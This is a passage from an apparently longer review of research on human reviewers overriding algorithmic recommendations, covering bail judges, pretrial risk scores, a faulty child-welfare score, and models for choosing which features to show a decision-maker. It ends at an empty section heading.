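A bail judge decides whether someone awaiting trial stays in jail or goes free, with or without conditions such as paying money. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city handled between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

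The judges had little opportunity to assess defendants in person. They generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. But they had a written report containing private information, including a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. In about 10 percent of cases, a court officer had also noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community.

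Comparing these judges with the algorithm is hard because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. A judge may also override the algorithm just because they are stricter or more lenient, which is a matter of preference, not skill.

To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the algorithm's group was the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. The researchers then had to estimate how many people in that group would have missed court or been arrested again, including those who were in jail.

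Angelova and colleagues could do this because judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases approximate what would happen if everyone below that score went free. For a range of risk scores, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent.

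By this method, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 percent in the journal version of the paper, published in 2025.

The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but this figure is much less certain. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that this rate would have been 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, so if that estimate is right, about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and judges were detaining the safer people. But the true rate for releasing everyone could be 16.7 percent,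 which is within the margin of error. In that case, about 21 percent of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and judges were detaining the riskier people.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. Under a more cautious method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But this result depends on the near-random assignment of judges. Without it, the data would be consistent with any share from 0 to 98 percent.

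### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify these judges individually, so they compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others. The differences between judges were not just luck, since those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

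The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and weighed its features in much the same way, but they differed in how they used private information. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's features alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were probably adding something useful. The worse judges did worse than their model and, like the clinicians in Goldberg's 1970 study, would have improved by applying their usual weights consistently.

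The worse judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or with an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Their release rate also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

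Skill at prediction may not explain the whole difference. The better judges were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If these measures prevent misconduct, they explain some of the better judges' success.

The better judges would be hard to identify in advance. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, so it could be due to chance.

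In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. This public pressure did not make them more accurate, as misconduct by defendants changed little. A recommendation may matter partly because it makes a decision easier to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks this may be because the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions.

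### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

A team that included the statistician Kosuke Imai tested another risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses only nine facts, eight about criminal history plus the person's age. A local formula turns it into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge received the score in about half of these cases.

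Randomisation offers a neat way round the missing outcomes. Take two invented groups of 100 defendants:

| | Released | Released and offended | Released and did not offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Judge with the score | 75 | 14 | 61 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would offend if released. The judge with the score released two fewer of these people, and so must have demanded bail from two more. By the same reasoning, this judge also demanded bail from three more people who would not have offended. Even without identifying these people, we can conclude that the score prevented two mistakes and caused three.

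In the real trial, the score did not significantly change the judge's accuracy, but it did influence the judge's decisions, which matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without the score and 75 percent with it. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25 percent, so the score seems to have changed which defendants had to post it more than how many did. The team's first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

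Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the recommendations had taken effect without a judge. They could calculate only a range, because a judge decided every case in the trial. Even so, the recommendations alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary demands for bail. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may help explain why this result appears to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the Dane County recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions and called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often. The Dane County trial also involved only one judge, who could have been as good as the best 10 percent of judges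 elsewhere.

The design may also have understated the score's influence. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might therefore ignore the score, but might use it if it came with every case.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on such tools and conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They find high rates of overriding and little evidence about when overrides help. They also explain how seeing a defendant can help or harm a judge's decision. A judge might notice real remorse or a gang tattoo, which the algorithm doesn't record, but the defendant's demeanour and the judge's tiredness can also sway the decision.

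### A fault in the child-welfare scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records on everyone connected with a report, including records of past welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. It shows a single score from 1 to 20. For children with the highest predicted risk of removal from home, it also displays a "mandatory" label, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

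A software fault sometimes made database queries return zeros for families that did have a history, so some of the tool's displayed scores were wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared both sets of scores with the screeners' decisions. The table shows what happened to reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

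| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | About 15% |

If screeners had relied only on the score, they would have investigated the same share of both groups. They investigated about twice as many of the reports whose scores were too low, and the visits that followed suggest they were right.

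Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those given it by mistake. Below the highest scores, however, they showed no clear sign of spotting overestimates.

This is strong evidence that reviewers can protect people from an algorithm's mistakes. The screeners were trained staff making real decisions, and no researcher could ethically have planted such errors in reports about children. The errors conflicted with information that the screeners could look up, whereas the large errors in Sele and Chugunova's student task may have been impossible to spot.

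The screeners heard the caller's account and could open the county's own records, which contained hundreds of pieces of data and showed the correct history even when the tool had used a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed them neither its inputs nor an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might equally have discouraged screeners from checking the original records.

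The results don't prove that screeners noticed errors in particular scores. Someone who gave every score the same modest weight, and otherwise relied on the call and the records, would also have investigated more of the underestimated reports. It is harder to explain in this way why, among reports that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered the predicted risk of removal by more than 12 points. With a constant weight, that share should have fallen with the score. But a missing history lowers a score most when the history is long, so the worst underestimates may also have been the easiest to recognise.

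After screeners began using the tool, they investigated more of the reports that it rated as high-risk and fewer of the others, while the overall share investigated stayed at about 45 percent. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18 to 21 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

Screeners also did better than the algorithm in a later study of the same county by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the screeners investigated was 9 percent. It would have been 20 percent if the algorithm had decided alone.

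### Doctors with patient information

Medical studies confirm that doctors have useful information that an algorithm lacks, but not that they combine it well with the algorithm's advice. The emergency doctors who treated patients with gastrointestinal bleeding knew things that the risk score did not include, yet the score alone would have been right more often than they were.

Similarly, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' 2023 experiment benefited from contextual information about the patient but not, on average, from AI predictions, which they underweighted and double-counted. Angelova and colleagues instead describe the result as no improvement from AI predictions unless the radiologists also had the contextual information. Under either description, the radiologists' extra information was useful, but they had difficulty using the AI.

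Doctors' departures from written guidelines are similar, because a guideline is also a recommendation that leaves out much about the patient. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a 2022 study they cite found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, which may be because they know when a guideline does not fit or because they are overconfident.

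Most newer experiments with language models have not measured how much people gain from knowing something the model does not. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, answered multiple-choice questions and had no patient in front of them.

### Private information, experience and visible faults

The three best-documented groups differed in several ways at once:

| | Bail judges | Child-welfare screeners | Radiologists |
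|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Charge details, officers' notes, personal circumstances | The call and the correct records | Contextual information about the patient |
| Experience without the tool | Unclear, as the city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s | Yes | Yes |
| Standard of comparison | The algorithm alone, at the same release rate | Decisions on reports with correct scores | Radiologists without AI |
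| Result | 90 percent did worse | Resisted many wrong scores | No average gain from AI |

Private information cannot be enough for good overrides, since all three groups had it, but it may be necessary. The better judges seem to have succeeded by using it well, and the screeners could not have resisted the faulty scores without the call or the records.

The radiologists had also worked without a tool, so that experience is not enough either. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that it helped the screeners, who knew how to read the raw records. They ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, but nobody has compared the two groups there. If experience does matter, an organisation could lose its ability to catch faults as staff who worked without the tool leave, even if the tool stays the same.

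The explanation that best fits the pattern is whether people can see signs of a fault. A screener who saw a low score for a family with a long record of abuse had a specific reason to doubt it. A judge usually has no such clue, because a sound algorithm's mistakes mostly concern people who go on to behave unexpectedly. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related distinction between tasks where people can in principle know the right answer, such as recognising a dog in a picture, and forecasts of what someone will do.

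But the difference may partly reflect how researchers measured success. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that was working properly, while De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether screeners resisted one that was malfunctioning. The screeners also rejected many correctly calculated scores, and the study did not establish how often they were right to do so. Compared with a working algorithm, the screeners might have done no better than the judges, and the judges might have caught an obvious error, such as a score that treated someone with ten convictions as a first offender.

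The clearest success came with the child-welfare tool, even though it draws on far more facts than the nine used by the Public Safety Assessment. Screeners could see that one important part of a family's history contradicted the score without weighing hundreds of facts. This is only a comparison between different workplaces, but it suggests that access to the original records can matter more than the number of features.

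### Decisions with several aims

Accuracy is a reasonable test for the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city because the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges also did not generally sacrifice accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the algorithm did, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

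An override that looks like an error may serve another legitimate purpose. Child-welfare screeners have to consider whether staff are available and whether someone has recently investigated the same family. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which Virginia judges who received risk scores for sentencing were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people regard it as a reason for a lighter sentence. A measure based only on reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake.

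People who agree on the aims can still disagree about how much each one matters. In Dane County, the judge's decisions were clearly better than the recommendations alone if an unnecessary demand for bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. When bail was compared with a new violent crime instead, the threshold was 0.35. Below those ratios, the data did not show which was better.

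A risk score may also fail to show how much a decision would change the risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would reduce one person's chance to 10 percent and leave the other's unchanged. Both have the same score, but a judge who could tell them apart would have good reason to treat them differently. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging decisions by what would happen under each option, including the harm of unnecessary detention.

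They applied this idea to a randomised trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges were stricter than the Public Safety Assessment recommended. Of the people it would have released, judges demanded cash bail from about 80 percent when they did not see the recommendation and about 72 percent when they did. Whether that was an improvement depends largely on values, and the case for showing judges the score is stronger the more harmful one considers cash bail to be.

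University admissions have no single correct answer. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university in 2022, with 19,545 applications. They built two models that were about equally good at predicting admission from grades, essays, activities and other information. Each application came with one model's score from 1 to 10, with the model chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, so the researchers could test whether being assigned the higher score improved an applicant's chances, without deliberately giving anyone a worse model.

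Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero. However, only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so the data are also compatible with a relative increase of about 25 percent in the chance of admission.

Admissions officers could read recommendation letters and counsellors' reports that the models did not have, and the university told them to use the score only as a rough guide. Their independence protected applicants from the arbitrary choice between two models, but it would also have limited any benefit from a better one. The experiment cannot show whether the officers' judgements were wise, because the models predicted the university's past decisions. An officer who departs from such a score may be missing a strong applicant or correcting a preference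 that the university no longer wants to follow.

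## Choosing a few features for the reviewer to see

The child-welfare screeners who resisted faulty scores had to find the important entries in a family's record themselves. An algorithm might instead search all the features of a case and show the reviewer only the few that matter most.

Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess analyse this idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm has access to every feature of a case and shows a person at most k of them, with their values. The person estimates the other features from what they know about cases in general, then decides. A highlighting policy is the algorithm's rule for choosing which features to show. It may choose the same features for every case or different ones for each.

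Guo and Spiess propose showing a person facts instead of a recommended number, because a person can check a fact, such as a floor area, and combine it with private information. A language model that selects the facts cannot invent one, since it only picks from the records. Their model contains no recommendation, so the person's task differs from that of a reviewer, who has a recommendation to adjust. If that recommendation already reflected the highlighted facts, a reviewer who adjusted for them would count them twice.

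### Naive and sophisticated readers

People learn different things from a highlighted fact depending on whether they ask why the algorithm chose it. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and makes a best guess about the rest, while a sophisticated reader knows the algorithm's rule for choosing facts and also draws conclusions from the choice. If a summary of a job application leaves out the applicant's references, a naive manager assumes they are ordinary, but a sophisticated manager considers what the omission suggests about them.

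In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a policy can show only one of two features. The first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or, say, 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The policy shows the first feature if their sum is odd and the second if it is even.

| First feature | Second feature | What the algorithm shows | Naive guess at the hidden feature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
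| 0 | 0 | Second is 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 9 | First is 0 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 0 | First is 1 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 9 | Second is 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A sophisticated reader makes no errors. For example, when they see that the first feature is 0, they know that the sum is odd and that the second feature must be 9. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, but it would be only 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second feature. Replacing 9 with a larger odd number can make the naive reader's loss arbitrarily large.

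The example is contrived, but the best policies for sophisticated readers often work like codes. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when every feature is a yes-or-no fact and the algorithm may show only one, so no known method reliably solves large versions of the problem in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because a sophisticated reader treats all cases with the same display as a group. Changing the display for one case changes what the reader infers in others, so the designer has to sort all the cases into groups at once. For naive readers, the algorithm can deal with each case separately.

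Real reviewers probably include both kinds. A later version of *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes a 2019 experiment by Benjamin Enke in which most participants either ignored how their information had been selected or fully allowed for it, with no sizeable group in between. A policy designed for a reader who only partly allows for selection might therefore suit hardly anyone. The same paper suggests that people are most likely to ignore selection when nothing reminds them of it, so a note explaining how the algorithm chose the facts might help.

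### Choosing one feature at a time

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers to limit how bad decisions can be, since a sophisticated reader with accurate beliefs does at least as well as a naive one under any policy. But checking every selection can take too long, because there are nearly two billion ways to choose ten features from 43.

A greedy method builds the selection one feature at a time. It calculates the error a naive reader would make after seeing each feature alone, and picks the feature that reduces the error most. It then repeats the calculation for the remaining features, allowing for what the first one already implies. It stops when it reaches the limit or when no single addition would reduce the error. Choosing ten features out of 43 takes at most 385 of these calculations.

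Another of Guo and Spiess's examples shows why the method sometimes stops early. Suppose a house is equally likely to have damp, a leaking roof or neither, but never has both, and the algorithm can show one fact. If the house has neither fault, a reader who sees nothing puts the chance of each fault at one third, and the squared error is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.22. If the algorithm shows that there is no damp, a naive reader raises the chance of a leak to one half, and the error grows to 0.25. The greedy method therefore shows nothing. If the house has a fault, the method shows it, and the reader knows that the other is absent.

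The greedy method can also miss facts that help only in combination. If the algorithm could show two facts in this example, showing "no damp" and "no leak" would remove all error, but the method would show neither because each does harm by itself.

When features are unrelated yes-or-no facts, it is best to show a naive reader the most surprising ones. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 unrelated points on a building, each with a 10 percent chance of a fault, and the screen has room for 50. The estimates of a reader who sees nothing have a total squared error of about 90. Showing the same 50 points for every building reduces the error only to about 85.5, because most of those points will be fine. Showing 50 faults reduces it to about 49.5. If the algorithm works down the list in a known order until it has found 50 faults, a sophisticated reader can also infer that every point it skipped was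 fine, which reduces the error to about 45.

### The housing simulation

Guo and Spiess also tested several policies on survey data for 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Each home had 44 characteristics, such as its size, building type, heating and owner-reported market value. They used a formula, rather than human participants, to simulate a naive reader who knew the average of every characteristic and all the correlations between them.

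The algorithm could show anything except the market value. Half of the loss measured how far the simulated reader's estimate was from that value, and the other half measured how badly the reader reconstructed the home's other characteristics. A reader who saw nothing had a loss of 1.

| Features shown | Loss with the best fixed list tested | Loss with greedy selection for each home |
|---|---|---|
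| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing up to ten features for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing a fixed list, and it also gave a lower loss than showing all 43 features. When the algorithm had no limit on the number of features but could stop early, it typically stopped at 25 and reached a loss of 0.13.

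Showing the most unusual features worked much less well. With ten features, the loss was 0.46, worse than the fixed list. An unusually large home also tends to have unusually many rooms and bathrooms, so the reader learns much the same thing several times.

According to Guo and Spiess, showing a few features works better than showing all of them because minor features can add noise to the reader's estimate of a home's value. This can happen with an individual home, but only someone who already knows the home's value can tell which features would mislead the reader. The greedy method scored each feature by comparing the reader's estimate with the home's actual value, so it could leave out a house's shabbiness if the house was worth a lot.

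A real selector would not have the answer, and one that did could display the answer itself instead of selecting features. Without the answer, a selector could hardly beat a reader who already combined all 43 features correctly. Access to the answer probably also explains part of the advantage over the fixed list. But a real selector would probably keep some of that advantage, since half of the loss concerned characteristics that it would have on record.

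The simulation also tested sophisticated readers, with up to three features. They did better than naive readers on artificial homes generated by the formula. On the real homes they did slightly worse, with a loss of 0.26 compared with 0.25 for naive readers when the greedy method chose three features. Guo and Spiess attribute this to differences between real homes and the formula. Drawing conclusions from a selection helps only if the reader understands how the selection was made.

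### When people misjudge what they see

Real people often give features the wrong weight, unlike the simulated readers, who knew exactly how much weight to give each one. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models people who start with the wrong weights and learn a feature's importance by seeing it. In its main example, an algorithm decides which of three unrelated tests a doctor should use to predict a patient's risk.

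Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the average squared error, while including it adds the square of the doctor's mistake about that weight.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should show the doctor tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. It should leave out test 1, even though it is the most informative, because the doctor would overreact to the result. Showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 from showing none. In general, showing a feature helps only if the person's weight on it has the right sign and is less than twice the true weight.

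The best choice changes if the doctor can learn. Suppose the doctor discovers a test's true weight after using it once. If the doctor sees all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If the doctor sees only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns test 1's weight. Over three patients, the errors add up to 0.2525 with all the tests and 0.2725 with two, so showing all three gives a lower total error by the third patient.

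The designer must choose how long to wait for that benefit. In the model, if the series of patients has no fixed end, including test 1 is worthwhile when each patient counts for at least 64 percent as much as the one before. For a doctor who learns more slowly, correcting only a tenth of the remaining mistake each time, the threshold is about 90 percent.

Noti and colleagues prove that when features are unrelated, the algorithm can do no better than choose one set of features and always show that set. Knowing a test's weight helps the doctor only when the result is available, so the algorithm gains nothing by teaching the doctor that weight and then dropping the test. This finding is compatible with the case for choosing different features for each home, because Guo and Spiess's algorithm picks from facts already on record, while the algorithm in this model picks tests before anyone knows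 the results.

The conclusion changes again when features are correlated. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) prove that always showing the same set can then be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. In their example, a doctor learns to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays and blood cultures alone. The doctor can guess a patient's oxygen level from those results but has never learned how much it matters, and so uses the guess badly. Seeing real oxygen readings for a brief period would improve the doctor's later diagnoses, even after the readings stop.

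The best policy is therefore to vary the features at first and then settle on one set. Finding it is NP-hard. In simulations where the algorithm could show only one of two features at a time, the best fixed choice achieved 93 percent of the best possible performance when the correlation was 0.5 and 53 percent when it was 0.99. The period of variation can be long, lasting about 50 decisions in one simulated case with a correlation of 0.6.

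Both models assume that people eventually learn the true weights of the features they see. This learning requires feedback, which many reviewers, such as bail judges, often lack. If people do not learn from their early mistakes, a policy that accepts those mistakes in order to teach them only makes decisions worse.

### What a selection leaves out

Hiding a test that doctors misread could be helpful simplification or manipulation, and Noti and colleagues see no formal difference between the two. They mention weather apps that show humidity because people understand it, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel. Few people would object to that, but they might object if an algorithm led doctors to order a costly or invasive test when a more informative one was available.

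A selector can also mislead people without showing them anything false. Suppose an apartment has 20 features that suggest a high price and 20 that suggest a low one, and the seller's software shows five of the first kind. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) analyses a reader who weighs the displayed evidence carefully but ignores how advocates chose it. The paper proves that this reader behaves like a fully rational person who wrongly believes that the selection did not depend on the evidence, so careful reading does not protect someone who ignores how the evidence was selected. Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, and acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive by omission.

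The choice of which features to show can favour the recommendation even if nobody intends it to. If software shows the features that contributed most to a high price, it will tend to show reasons for a high price. That would be a poor way to help a reviewer find mistakes.

The selecting algorithm may also share the recommending algorithm's omissions and errors. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature formula overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A selector built on that formula would have shown the bathrooms and the floor area but not the number of bedrooms, to which the formula gave no weight. The three bathrooms were so odd because the apartment had only one bedroom. In Allegheny County, a selector that drew on the same faulty queries as the score would have reported that some families had no history when the original records showed one.

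A selector can also go wrong by misjudging how much a feature matters. In the example with three tests, if the algorithm estimated the weight of test 1 at more than 0.4 when it is really 0.3, it would include the test for a single patient and raise the error from 0.0925 to 0.2525. Noti and colleagues show that the loss from such mistakes is bounded when the estimates are only slightly wrong. But this bound applies to features the algorithm already has, and a selector can't show the reviewer a fact that is missing from its data.

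One way to reduce shared blind spots is to select features from information that the recommending system does not use. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to search the information available to a supervisor for signals that add to another system's recommendation. It applies the method to medical diagnosis, content moderation and scientific paper review. A simpler safeguard would be to let reviewers open the full record whenever they want and use the selection only as a starting point.

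### Experiments with people

In some experiments, people saw only the information an algorithm had selected. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022), 110 online workers read excerpts from film reviews and judged whether each review was positive or negative. An algorithm had chosen the excerpts as the basis for its own verdicts, and the researchers masked all the other words.

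Workers who saw excerpts containing 10 percent of a review were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for workers who saw randomly chosen words. Longer excerpts were more useful than random words, and accuracy began to level off at about 40 percent of the text. Very short excerpts can mislead by leaving out context. For example, "life-affirming" sounds like praise unless the reader also sees the "not" before it.

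These results suggest that strictly limiting the number of features could do harm, though facts about an apartment depend less on one another than words in a sentence do. The experiment also used only reviews that the algorithm had classified correctly, so it did not test whether excerpts help people notice an algorithm's mistakes.

A system can draw a reviewer's attention to a few features without hiding the others. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, one explanation that made AI help more useful highlighted certain features while keeping all of them on the screen. The experiment's 421 online participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI system's prediction. The highlights marked the features through which the prediction could add most to human judgement, based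 on earlier estimates by other people.

With an AI system that used all six features, people's revisions reduced the average error by 6.9 percentage points when they saw the highlights and a chart of feature contributions, 5.9 points when they saw the chart alone, and 6.0 points when they saw only the prediction. A second system had less to add to what people already knew. With that system, revisions reduced the error by 5.3 points when people saw the highlights, compared with an average of 6.0 across all the displays. Highlighting may therefore distract people when the AI has little to add.

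In the experiment, the researchers had relabelled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that participants could not interpret them. The second AI system did not use these two features. Participants could learn almost nothing about the house from a highlight on Feature Y, but it may have helped them decide when to rely more on the prediction. If so, highlights could help reviewers vary the weight they give to recommendations from case to case, even when they cannot judge the highlighted facts.

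## Limiting and redirecting overrides, and what the law requires

Highlighting a few features changes what a reviewer sees, but the reviewer still decides what to do with the recommendation. An organisation can also change the reviewer's role, for example by asking a narrower question or sending only some cases for human review.

### Asking only for what the reviewer alone knows

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) suggests asking planners how much an algorithm's forecast should change to allow for information that only they have, rather than asking for their own forecast, as a company normally would. The algorithm then uses this "private information adjustment" as an input, and the company can use past cases to estimate how much weight to give it.

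With enough past cases, a computer can correct any mistake that a planner makes consistently. If a planner always thinks that each unit of a product's public feature adds 1.2 to demand when it adds 1.6, the computer can estimate the missing 0.4 from past sales and add it back. The computer cannot correct errors that vary at random from one product to the next, and a direct forecast contains more of these because the planner has to judge everything about the product.

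Suppose the correct adjustment is typically 10 units of demand in either direction. The planner's random error is typically 20 units when judging what the algorithm also knows, and 5 units when judging private information. A direct forecast then differs from the recommendation by the correct adjustment plus both errors. To minimise squared error, the computer should multiply that difference by

100 / (100 + 400 + 25) = 0.19

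and so throw away most of what the planner knows. A private information adjustment contains only the smaller error, so the best multiplier is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If the planner answers "add 20", the computer adds 16.

The table shows the typical error that remains, leaving out noise that nobody could predict. Without the planner, it would be 10.

| Random error about shared information | Random error about private information | Remaining error, direct forecast | Remaining error, private information adjustment |
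|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the narrower question has this advantage for anyone who makes random errors, and that perfectly consistent forecasters do equally well with either question. The advantage grows with random error about shared information and shrinks with random error about private information. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

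The method should suit systems with many features, because the planner does not have to weigh those features. But the planner still has to know which facts the algorithm lacks and how far its features already imply them, as in the example of the apartment on the busy road.

Asking for the fact itself may work better. If estate agents record whether each apartment is on a busy road, the algorithm can estimate the effect of a busy road beyond what its other data already account for. This requires data on many apartments on busy roads. Something as rare as a burst pipe may never occur often enough, and the company then needs the agent's own estimate of its effect.

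### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Many public bodies show the reviewer the system's assessment first and ask them to confirm or change it, so the reviewer never has to state their own judgement. RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, works this way. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite a finding that officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials accepted bad assessments, because the 3.2 percent covers inmates at every risk level and 18 percent may still be well above the reoffending rate for the others.

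Agudo and colleagues suspected that people treat the assessment as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the last one wrongly. About half the participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others gave their judgement first.

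Across this and a second experiment, wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw the assessment before judging. Part of this difference comes from the design, because people who judged first had not yet seen the wrong assessment. The experiments are better evidence that a recommendation influences judgement than that judging first helps people reject a bad one afterwards. The participants were also laypeople, and the witness statements made the AI's error unusually easy to spot.

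Having reviewers judge a case before they see the recommendation has a drawback when the recommendation is good. They may average their own number with it, even if their number rests on four features and the recommendation on 300. In the apartment experiments, people who priced every apartment before seeing the model's predictions moved only a little over halfway towards them. In the 2025 trial with clinicians and a language model, accuracy was slightly higher when the model gave its opinion first. Judging first may therefore be most useful where reviewers mainly have to catch obvious faults.

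### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

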